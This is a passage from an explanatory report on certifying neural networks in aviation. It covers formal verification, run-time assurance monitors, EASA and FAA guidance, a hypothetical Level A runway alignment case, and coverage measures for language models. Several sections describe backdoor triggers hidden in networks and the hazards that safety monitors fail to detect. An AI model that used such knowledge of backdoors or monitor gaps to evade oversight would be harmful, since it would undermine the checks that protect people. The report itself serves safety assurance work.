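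The bound in the first step is loose because it treats the two units as if they could both output 1 on the same input. Splitting removes this error, but each split can double the number of cases. Bounds often show that a unit stays on, or stays off, throughout the region, so verifiers avoid most splits. Once every unit in a case is fixed on or off, the network is linear there, and linear programming can settle the case exactly.

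Katz and colleagues applied their verifier, Reluplex, to the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues explain that one of the properties requires the system not to alert if the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. The input region for this property covers large distances, high speeds for the aircraft carrying the system and low speeds for the intruder, and the constraint applies to the score for "clear of conflict".

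### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same properties are now an easy benchmark in an annual contest for verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Some of those failures may be unimportant, because the contest checks four of the properties on all 45 networks, including any that the properties were not meant for.

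The next table gives results from the same contest for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines bounding and splitting on a graphics processor.

| Networks | Weights and biases in each | Properties settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68 to 76 thousand | 125 of 200 |
| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
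| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the organisers' VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the proposers had removed the properties that a simple method could prove, so the tool's success rate on a fair sample would be higher. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

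*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and benchmark networks with up to 138 million parameters. The largest network is again VGG-16, so the upper limit on size did not change in 2026. The competition's language benchmark uses a network with only about 4,000 parameters. This network classifies sentences that a separate language model has turned into lists of numbers, and the tools do not verify the language model itself.

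For images, the harder problem is stating the input region. Most image properties cover only one photograph and slight changes to its pixels, which is very little of what an aircraft's camera might see. One benchmark, based on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, avoids this by placing a second network in front that generates a view of the taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers for other variation in the scene. The region is then a range for each number, and several tools in the 2025 contest settled all 60 properties. But the proofs apply only to images that the second network can generate.

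### Whether to trust the verifier

DO-333 requires sound methods, meaning methods that never declare a property true when it may be false. Kaulen and colleagues included a benchmark that tests this with 50 false properties whose counterexamples are well hidden. Of the three tools that reported results, one reported 12 of the false properties as proved and another reported 18. The third, α,β-CROWN, found all 50 counterexamples, though its developers had proposed the benchmark.

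The organisers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded intermediate results differently. In 2026 they fixed a reference environment for checking counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases can still depend on the machine. An applicant would have to show that a proof about the mathematical model of the network also holds for the flight computer's arithmetic. Under DO-178C, a team that proves properties of source code and flies the compiled program already has to show something similar.

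A high place in the contest therefore isn't enough for a certifier. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, is a verifier that its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It may be sound, but someone would have to establish that separately. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want each tool to output a proof, so that a certifier could rely on a small checking program instead of a large verifier.

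### A network that did not turn away

*Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) applies Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to a network that had already flown in a controlled experiment with two general aviation aircraft. The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. Its developers trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, penalising it for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and rewarding it for returning to its route.

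The researchers looked at encounters in which the intruder is exactly 2,000 metres away, where a safe network should not let the distance shrink. For two aircraft at the same speed, this requirement can be written as a linear rule, which Marabou can handle. For example, if the intruder is on the right and its heading is 1 degree to the right of the aircraft's own, the aircraft may turn right by at most 1 degree in the next second, because a 2-degree turn would bring the two aircraft closer. The researchers checked only relative headings within 3 degrees either way, because outside that range no turn the network could order in one second would change whether the distance shrinks.

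Using Marabou, Liu and colleagues found violations at every intruder angle they tried. They think the network had little chance to learn because the simulator had seldom put it in this position during training. The network also failed to behave as expected in five of the six familiar encounters they wrote down, such as a head-on approach or an overtaking intruder. It did pass one check that Cofer (2023) describes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by always turning away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away.

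The counterexamples show that the network can make the wrong choice at the boundary, but not how often a flight would reach that boundary. A proof that no counterexamples existed would have held only for the angles the researchers chose, because Marabou accepts only linear constraints and they had to fix one of the angles in each query. Still, flight testing had not kept this network off an aircraft, and the study found a serious fault in it with only a written requirement.

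Each of these checks covers a single decision, but a collision usually follows from several. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, note that researchers usually verify the ACAS Xu networks without modeling the aircraft's motion. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, included that motion by using verifiers to bound a network's advisories and then computing every way an encounter could develop. Networks inspired by ACAS X were proven safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within stated limits, but relaxing those limits led to potentially unsafe encounters. DO-333 would require the applicant to justify the limits.

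### Behaviour that nobody listed

A proof covers only the inputs in its specified region. A network could satisfy the ACAS Xu property about a distant, slow intruder and still steer towards every nearby aircraft. A team could also prove that slight changes to 10,000 clean images of digits never alter a network's answer, yet the network might still classify any image with a white square in the corner as a "7", because the square changes the pixels it covers by far more than the proof allows.

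One remedy is to specify what must never happen, whatever causes it. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) worked out the encounters in which each advisory is safe to give. It then used Reluplex to search for encounters where a network gave an advisory outside its safe region, and found thousands. Because the specification covered every advisory, nobody had to guess what would trigger a bad one. This comes much closer to DO-333's idea of completeness than a list of ten properties does, but it depends on having only a few numerical inputs and a good theory of what makes an advisory unsafe.

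A second remedy is to derive rules from the network itself. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes a NASA tool called Prophecy, which infers likely rules of the form "if σ holds for the input, the output satisfies P" and then tries to prove them. An engineer could read the rules and look for any that don't correspond to a requirement. But σ may be an activation pattern, which has no traceable meaning, so the engineer would know that a proven rule is true without knowing which situations it describes.

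Cofer concludes that proof may support even Level A, but only for networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, where a team may be able to show that the network has no unintended function. Networks that process images will not yet meet the Level A objectives.

### Bounding the network while it runs

Run-time assurance leaves the network unproved and limits what it can do to the aircraft. A monitor checks the system continuously, and if the system is about to break a limit, a switch hands control to a simpler, verified fallback. The standards organisation ASTM first published F3269, a standard for this architecture, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is for systems that contain functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards.

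Cofer lists several things a monitor can check: the network's inputs, in case they come from a region where it performs badly; its internal activity; its outputs; or the state of the aircraft, such as its position on the runway. Monitoring the aircraft's state is the most useful against unintended function, because it doesn't depend on identifying why the network went wrong. If a white square on the taxiway made a network steer towards the grass, a monitor that measured the distance from the centre line could still stop the aircraft.

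The coverage rules fit this architecture well. The monitor, the switch and the fallback are ordinary programs with written requirements, so all five conditions can hold for them. Suppose the monitor contains the line "if too far from the centre line or no valid position then halt". An MC/DC gap on "no valid position" would mean that no test had shown that losing the position signal stops the aircraft, and an engineer would know which test to add.

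The architecture may also make the network easier to change. According to Cofer, the goal for F3269 is a standard good enough for the FAA to let developers of unmanned aircraft update the complex function without recertifying the vehicle.

### The taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace tried this on a system in which a network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and the estimate guides the steering. According to Assured Autonomy, the research project's website, the team built the demonstration on Deep Taxi, a Boeing platform. The safety requirement was to keep the aircraft on the pavement, and a second aim was to avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily.

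Three monitors estimated the same sideways error by conventional means. The preferred one used GPS velocity, another used classical image processing to find the centre line, and the third used acceleration measurements when neither of the others was available. A selector picked the estimate with the highest confidence, and another component then issued a command for normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The team generated the selector and the command component from formal specifications, with a proof that each was correct. A further monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and helped determine when the aircraft could resume after an intervention.

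They tested the arrangement on deliberately badly trained networks. One had seen only morning images and taxied at four in the afternoon, and another had seen only afternoon images and taxied at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the mechanism works against a defect its designers had planted, but they don't measure how often it would miss other defects or stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

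### Whether the monitor is any simpler

The main objection, which Cofer raises in the same slides, is that it may be impossible to define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network.

Taxiing avoids this problem because GPS can measure the aircraft's position without interpreting a picture, and because an aircraft on the ground can stop. But GPS also weakens the case for the network, since a monitor that always had a precise position could steer the aircraft itself. The network is useful only if it performs better than the monitor, yet the monitor must still be accurate enough to detect a dangerous error.

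Because an aircraft can't stop in flight, Collins used a backup planner that produced its own route in a later demonstration of collision avoidance. Other software predicted where each route would lead and chose between them. The team again tested a deliberately defective network. This kind of fallback has to solve the same problem as the network, though perhaps less efficiently. That is acceptable for collision avoidance because engineers know how to avoid collisions without machine learning.

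Run-time monitoring is much harder for a network whose whole job is perception. A monitor for a network that reads airport signs would also have to recognise signs, unless the aircraft carried a map of them. Using a second network to do this would bring back all the problems of the first. A monitor also protects only against the hazards it measures. In the taxiing demonstration, an aircraft could stay on the centre line and drive into a parked truck without any of the position monitors detecting an error.

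## What regulators and standards bodies ask for instead

Input coverage, proofs and run-time monitors each supply part of the evidence that structural coverage can't for a neural network. Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on the data, the training and the tests of the finished network, and have mostly kept networks out of Levels A and B, where the coverage rules are strictest.

### Learning assurance

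EASA's main requirement is learning assurance, which means evidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a network's data and training. The aim is a network that meets its requirements and copes with new inputs and disturbances. Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024) gives detailed guidance for "Level 1 & 2" machine learning. The levels describe how a system shares work with people. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works in a team with one, and Level 3 is advanced automation. These AI levels are separate from Levels A to E, which grade the consequences of a failure.

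Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests against each set of requirements. EASA draws learning assurance as a W, with extra strokes in the middle for the network. For a network that reads airport signs, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Requirements: the team defines the operational design domain and writes requirements for the network and for its data, such as how many images must show poor visibility.
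2. Data: the team collects and labels images and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions during development, and a test set.
3. Training: the team chooses a type of network and a loss function, sets acceptable levels of error, and trains the network.
4. Verification: the team runs the trained network on the test set and checks it against its requirements.
5. Implementation: the team converts the network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run, and checks what the conversion has changed.
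6. Second verification: the team runs the converted network on the test set and then tests the whole system.

In a safety-related application, the test set must have no images in common with the other two sets. EASA also warns that if the team finds a fault in step 4 and goes back to change the data or the training, the test set may no longer be valid and the team may need a new one. With the HETE-2 satellite's software, by contrast, programmers could correct the check for deployed paddles and repeat the test that had exposed the fault. EASA's rule is a sensible response to the lack of an available remedy, the fifth condition, but it makes each repair expensive.

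### Coverage, traceability and unintended behaviour

RTCA's companion document to DO-178C gives three purposes for structural coverage analysis. The table pairs each purpose with the parts of EASA's guidance that come closest to serving it.

| Purpose of structural coverage | Closest evidence in EASA's guidance |
|---|---|
| Establish how thorough the requirements-based tests were | An analysis of whether the test cases cover every requirement; checks that the data sets are complete and representative |
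| Show that the team verified the structure | A description of the network's design; tests of its stability throughout the operational design domain |
| Help to show that there is no unintended function | Tests with adversarial inputs and with inputs outside the domain; records that trace the data to its source |

The first row is the best match. EASA keeps DO-178C's check that every requirement has tests. It replaces the measurement on the code with a check of whether the data cover the domain. This second check has the weaknesses of any input coverage measure.

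Traceability also means something different. DO-178C requires each line of code to be traceable to a requirement, whereas EASA asks for each data set to be traceable to its source and for every operation on the data to be reproducible. In the runway sign project, these records would help an engineer trace a badly placed box in a training image to a mistake in the simulator set-up, but they wouldn't help anyone find out why unit 217 exists.

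Some decisions made during training, such as shrinking every camera image before it reaches the network, don't come from a higher-level requirement. EASA treats these as derived requirements, a category that DO-178C also uses, and the applicant has to pass them to the engineers who assess the system's safety. This review covers people's design decisions but not what the training program has written into the weights.

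EASA lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges for machine learning. Its closest objective to a search for such behaviour is the one on robustness, under which applicants should include adversarial test cases. EASA defines these more broadly than most researchers do, as cases that don't come from the requirements but may affect the network's expected behaviour. A tester could therefore include an image with a white square in the corner, but would have no equivalent of a coverage report to lead them to it. EASA considers formal methods promising for the robustness objective, but says current research limits them to local evaluations.

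### How far a generalisation bound can go

EASA also asks applicants for quantified generalisation bounds. One classical bound, which the concept paper reproduces, limits the gap between a network's error in training and its expected error in service:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how wide a variety of functions the network could have learned. The bound tightens with more data and loosens with a more flexible network.

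As a rough illustration, suppose that d for one ACAS Xu network equals its number of weights and biases, 13,305, which is probably an underestimate. Each network's share of the 120 million table entries is about 2.7 million. If these were random samples and δ were 0.001, the bound would be about 17 percentage points. Under this bound, a network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong one time in six. Reducing the bound to 1 percentage point would take about 1.65 billion examples.

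EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests using the test results instead to calculate a bound that doesn't depend on the network's size. By a standard inequality, about 38,000 independent test inputs are enough to estimate the true error rate to within 1 percentage point, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

That is practical, and useful for a network with a target of 95 per cent accuracy. It does not help with the failure rates for Level A, which by Butler and Finelli's argument would take billions of tests to demonstrate.

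### What EASA accepts, and how binding its guidance is

EASA describes Issue 02 of its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. The paper isn't law, but EASA can apply its objectives to a particular aircraft project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the applicant and the agency will deal with an unusual feature.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning that contain no Level A or Level B items. An applicant can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. For unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no correct answers attached, EASA's initial limit is Level D, partly because generalisation bounds are harder to obtain.

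EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, including operations with no human user present. The comment period ended on 12 August. Discussing more autonomous systems in proposed guidance does not mean that EASA accepts them at Level A.

EASA is also preparing binding rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

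### The joint standard, ED-324

EASA's rules will need a detailed industry standard to support them, as DO-178C supports its software rules. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The first issue covers only networks trained by supervised learning that don't change in service. It applies at Levels C and D, and a team can't use it if the safety assessment assigns a higher level. The committee plans a second issue to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

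The standard adds a layer between the system and its software. It treats the trained network and the processing of its inputs and outputs as a single unit, called a machine learning constituent. Within this layer, the team writes requirements, manages the data, trains the network and verifies it. The team then implements the network under DO-178C or the equivalent hardware standard, neither of which changes.

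Dmitriev and colleagues used a similar arrangement for their runway sign classifier, in which the software team received the trained network as a finished design. This avoids the hopeless task of tracing each weight to a requirement. The inference code is still ordinary software, and DO-178C's coverage rules still apply to it.

The hand-over creates a new risk that the program that flies may differ from the network the team verified. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the team has to check the implemented network after integrating it into the wider software or system, because examining the software or hardware items one at a time can't show that the two match. For example, a programmer could implement every layer correctly, but the camera software could supply brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 to a network trained on a scale from 0 to 1.

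ED-324 is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in that month's annual report. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which tracks the committee's work, still described the document as a draft and gave a target of 31 December 2026. Applicants therefore can't yet cite a published version, and even after publication, the standard will become a recognised means of compliance only when the authorities accept it.

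### The FAA's approach

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for using existing processes wherever they work, starting with low-risk uses, and approving networks that stop changing before they fly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also has doubts about ED-324, because the draft places more emphasis on how developers build a network than on evaluating the finished one.

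DO-178C is mostly about process, but structural coverage is one of the measurements it requires of the finished code. A standard that replaced this measurement with more records about data and training would lose a check on the product itself. The drafting committee would probably dispute that this describes its standard, since its slides call the standard's approach performance-based.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained network. It expects applicants to write requirements based on them and show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The last column of the table gives example questions an applicant might ask about a network that recommends cruising altitudes.

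| Characteristic | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data | How often does it recommend the same altitude as the conventional calculation? |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside and outside its operational design domain | What does it recommend for an aircraft heavier than any it was designed for? |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use | How far from the best altitude will it be on new flights? |
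| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How much reliance does the evidence justify? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Does one degree of air temperature change the recommendation? |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Do the data include short flights in very cold air? |

The first five concern the relation between inputs and outputs, and the sixth concerns the data. A team could measure all six without looking inside the network.

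The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour also differs from the one behind the coverage rules. It covers only the network's output for inputs outside the operational design domain, whereas the maintenance-mode line in the wheels-up warning could act in normal conditions. Under the FAA's definition, a backdoor whose trigger lay inside the domain would count as an error in the intended behaviour. An applicant would look for it by measuring the error rate, which a rare trigger would barely affect.

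NASA researchers who advised the FAA took a position similar to EASA's. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list coverage as necessary evidence, but they mean how well the network's input space and data cover the requirements. They do not specify how much evidence would be sufficient at each level.

### The cruise-level network

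The FAA has approved a method for certifying at least one neural network. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot and uses a compact neural network instead of a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because the pilot makes the decision, which puts the function at Level D.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and how the company had collected them, the training process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the FAA's usual way to settle a novel question on one project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the issue paper applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards,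 and the FAA did not relax the normal assurance requirements for the network's level.

The project is a precedent for approving a network on evidence about its data and performance, but not for replacing structural coverage, because DO-178C doesn't require any at Level D. The function can also be calculated conventionally, so Collins had an independent source of correct answers, which is usually unavailable for a network that interprets photographs.

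### The Level C ceiling

Comparing the levels shows how little of the coverage problem the new guidance has to solve.

| Level | Structural coverage that DO-178C requires | Guidance for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Statement, decision and MC/DC | None agreed |
| B | Statement and decision | None agreed |
| C | Statement | EASA's concept paper and the draft of ED-324 |
| D | None | EASA's concept paper, the draft of ED-324 and the FAA's issue paper |

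MC/DC is required only at Level A and decision coverage only at Levels A and B, so a standard that stops at Level C doesn't need a replacement for either. The only structural measure left is statement coverage, which a network's inference code satisfies almost automatically.

The ceiling probably has little to do with MC/DC itself. The committee's slides present it as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say only that there is no agreement yet on guidance for Levels A and B. Level C isn't easy either, because DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements apply there and the committee had to design a new layer to deal with them. The ceiling is a reasonable precaution, but it means that neither EASA's initial guidance nor ED-324 will settle whether other evidence can replace MC/DC.

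An aircraft maker could still use a network in a more critical function if run-time assurance limits the harm it can do.

### Overarching Properties

In July 2026 the FAA published an attempt to make a case at Level A, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for GE Aerospace and GE Vernova. The FAA sponsored the project, but the report states that it isn't FAA policy. The system is hypothetical, and the researchers assumed Level A to make it a demanding test of their method.

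The Overarching Properties are three general properties that a product must have to count as safe. The FAA and NASA are considering them as the basis for an alternative to existing standards. The definitions come from a 2019 report by Holloway of NASA and are easiest to follow with the wheels-up warning as an example.

| Property | Definition | A fault in the wheels-up warning that would violate it |
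|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour | The requirements forget the flaps |
| Correctness | The implementation does what the definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions | The requirements include the flaps, but the program omits them |
| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable impact | The leftover maintenance-mode line silences the warning in flight |

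In conventional software, structural coverage contributes most to Innocuity. This property is slightly more lenient than DO-178C, which requires a team to remove extraneous code or account for it. Under Innocuity, such code can stay if the team shows that it is harmless.

Under the Overarching Properties, the applicant writes an argument for each property, made up of a claim and the premises that support it, and has to supply evidence for every premise. The properties don't specify tests or documents. An applicant could in principle include a coverage measurement as evidence, but nothing in the three definitions requires one.

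### The runway alignment system

The imagined system steers an aircraft to the middle of the runway after touchdown. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, in which an input filter rejects abnormal images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. A person can override the autopilot in only one of the system's two versions, but the researchers assume that a failure could be catastrophic in both.

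They used an existing research network that takes the 128 pixels of a heavily downsampled greyscale image as input and has hidden layers of 16, 8 and 8 units. It closely resembles TinyTaxiNet, the network in which Usman and colleagues found that about a third of the units never switched on. The training data were 179,327 images from a flight simulator, all showing one runway from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna.

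The network's mean squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 on morning, afternoon and overcast images, and 15.7 at night. A version trained only on morning images had an error of 103 at night. Training on all four conditions greatly reduced the night error, but it was still about five times the error in the other conditions.

Paul and colleagues then assessed what could go wrong at each level of the system. The aircraft could lose its steering or steer the wrong way. The perception subsystems could cause this by supplying no data or misleading data. A network could contribute by responding badly to a slightly distorted image or by receiving images unlike its training data. The researchers turned some of these failure conditions into requirements. Under one requirement, the training data must include every known non-adversarial variation that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions.

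### What the argument puts in place of coverage

The argument for Intent depends on the requirements and the development data. The requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the data must suit the foreseeable conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. A reviewer who can't find the backdoor in the weights of Usman and colleagues' digit network might find the altered images when checking the training data for such samples.

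For Correctness, the team uses a separate set of qualification data to verify the network against its requirements, first as trained and then as implemented on the aircraft's computer or a suitable stand-in. The network's developers must not see this data, since they could otherwise tune the network to pass. This partly restores independent expected results, the fourth condition for an informative gap.

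Innocuity was the hardest to argue. The definition refers to parts of the implementation that the requirements don't call for, but engineers can't always identify parts of a neural network and trace them to requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore replaced the question about parts with one about effects. Their argument has four steps:

1. A failure condition is any behaviour of the network component that could contribute to an unacceptable impact on the system.
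2. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition.
3. A requirement, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its output, mitigates each of them.
4. Therefore no part of the component can cause an unacceptable impact.

The safety assessment and the mitigations serve the same purpose as coverage analysis in conventional software. The conclusion follows if the second and third steps hold, but the researchers concede that it is hard to prove that a list of such a system's real-world failure conditions is complete.

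The broad definition in the first step makes this less of a problem than it seems. A misleading estimate of position counts as a failure condition whatever caused it, so nobody has to predict that a patch of snow or a white square will be the trigger. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues gained the same advantage by specifying safe regions for every collision-avoidance advisory. The network that estimates position has only two outputs, so the ways they can be wrong are fairly easy to list.

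The harder task is then to detect a wrong output in flight. The network has no other information to check its answer against, so the design uses three cameras and three networks. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

### Whether three networks are enough

Suppose each of three networks gives a dangerously wrong answer on one landing in 1,000. If the errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on one landing in a billion. But if one in 100 of those errors has a cause that affects all three, such as darkness, they will fail together on about one landing in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often.

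The networks' errors are likely to have shared causes, and Knight and Leveson's experiment is again a reason for caution. The three cameras look at the same runway in the same light, and networks with the same training data would probably share a weakness at night. If all three networks make the same mistake, they agree, so the check doesn't detect it. Read literally, the requirement also wouldn't apply if two networks agreed on a wrong answer and the third was right.

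Paul and colleagues call their use of three networks a simple notional example, so these weaknesses don't refute their general method. A designer could add a different kind of sensor, such as the GPS monitor in the Collins taxiing demonstration. But the weaknesses show how much of the Level A case depends on equipment outside the network. The report's example requirements also set no limit on the network's error, so a tester couldn't use them to decide whether its performance at night is acceptable.

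MC/DC still has a role in this design. The proposed hybrid approach allows conventional components to continue to follow DO-178C. The check for disagreement is ordinary logic, so MC/DC can reveal untested conditions in it, just as it can in a run-time monitor. For example, it can show that the third network never had the deciding vote in any test.

The report ends with open questions, including how to define an abnormal image for the input filter, how to test whether data are representative, how to detect a network's failures in flight, and how to estimate the probability of those failures. Without that probability, an applicant can't show that three networks are reliable enough for a catastrophic failure condition. DO-178C doesn't require such a probability for conventional software, partly because people can inspect the program, but the Overarching Properties don't make a network easier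 to inspect.

### Outside aviation

For cars, where ISO 26262 also recommends MC/DC, ISO has added a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024).

Neuron-level criteria have received more official attention in general software testing. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), which gives guidelines on testing AI-based systems, describes several of them, including neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage. It is a technical report, a type of ISO document that provides information and contains no requirements, so developers don't have to measure neuron coverage or reach any particular figure.

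## Coverage measures for language models

The neuron-level criteria in ISO's technical report come from work on networks that turn one image, or a few sensor readings, into one answer. A large language model instead generates text from text, and its units rarely have a single clear function. Researchers have still measured neuron coverage on language models, and some now measure coverage of features, which are patterns of internal activity that people can often name.

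### What changes in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)
next h = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

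Here h holds the lists for all the tokens, and engineers call this running total the residual stream. The feed-forward part resembles the networks in earlier sections, but attention gives each token information from the tokens before it. The layer compares a token with each earlier one, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average their information. If the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is 0.7v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.1v₃, where each v is one token's contribution. The shares depend on the text, so the connection between two positions changes from prompt to prompt, whereas every connection in an ACAS Xu network has a fixed weight.

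A ReLU unit is off when its sum is negative. Most language models use smooth functions, which let a small value through even when the sum is negative, so the tester has to decide what counts as "on". Zhou and colleagues set this threshold by hand at 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50 for four models. Their ordinary prompts covered 51 per cent of the attention outputs in one model and 53 per cent in another, but because the thresholds differed, these figures don't show which model the prompts exercised more thoroughly.

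A language model also represents far more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units, and one unit might respond to legal citations, Korean text and football scores. A test that activates that unit may exercise only one of these uses.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A test is therefore a whole conversation, and the tester can't write all of it in advance because a sensible second question may depend on the model's first answer.

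Each unit has a separate value at every token, and researchers differ on which values to count. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts a unit as covered if it exceeds the threshold at any point while the model is writing, so longer answers give each unit more chances. Zhou and colleagues mainly use the last token of the prompt. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages each unit's values over the tokens. With a threshold of 0.25, a unit that reaches 5 on one token and 0 on the other 99 is covered under *LeCov*'s rule but not under the averaging rule, because its average is 0.05.

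### The number of pairs to cover

Sign-sign coverage, the neural version of MC/DC, requires tests for every pair of units in adjacent layers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists the dimensions of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 values per token. The model has 63 pairs of adjacent layers, so there are 5,120² × 63, or about 1.65 billion, pairs of values to cover.

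| What the tests must cover | One ACAS Xu network | Qwen3.5-27B, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| Values above a threshold (neuron coverage) | 300 | 327,680 |
| Pairs in adjacent layers (sign-sign coverage) | 12,500 | 1.65 billion |

This leaves out the units inside the attention and feed-forward parts. Sun and colleagues needed at least half a second to look for one pair of tests in a small digit network. At half a second each, trying every pair in the table once would take 26 years.

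Finding suitable tests is a bigger problem than the number of pairs. Sign-sign coverage needs two tests between which one value changes sign and the other 5,119 in its layer don't. If each sign had only a 1 per cent chance of changing between two prompts, independently of the rest, the chance that all 5,119 stayed the same would be 0.99⁵¹¹⁹, or about 5 in 10²³. For digits, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by altering pixels very slightly. Text can't be altered so slightly, because the smallest possible change is to replace, add or remove a token.

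Ren and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their study because of the computation it requires, and neither Xie and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues measured it. All three studies report results only for simpler criteria.

### More topics, more coverage

Xie and colleagues adapted k-multisection coverage to attention. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head outputs a long list of numbers, so the researchers reduced the list to a summary, such as its mean or variance, and divided the range of that summary into sections. They also defined three criteria for units and two for the model's uncertainty.

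They then made sets of 1,000 questions, starting from questions in one, two, three or all of the categories in a benchmark about common misconceptions. On LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, questions from one category covered 90.8 per cent of the units, and questions from all categories covered 99.6 per cent. Coverage of the attention heads' mean outputs rose only from 8.0 to 9.4 per cent. Every set had the same number of questions, so this is fair evidence that coverage rises with variety. But the first measure was almost at its maximum with a single category and the second stayed very low even with all of them, so they give a tester little guidance on when to stop.

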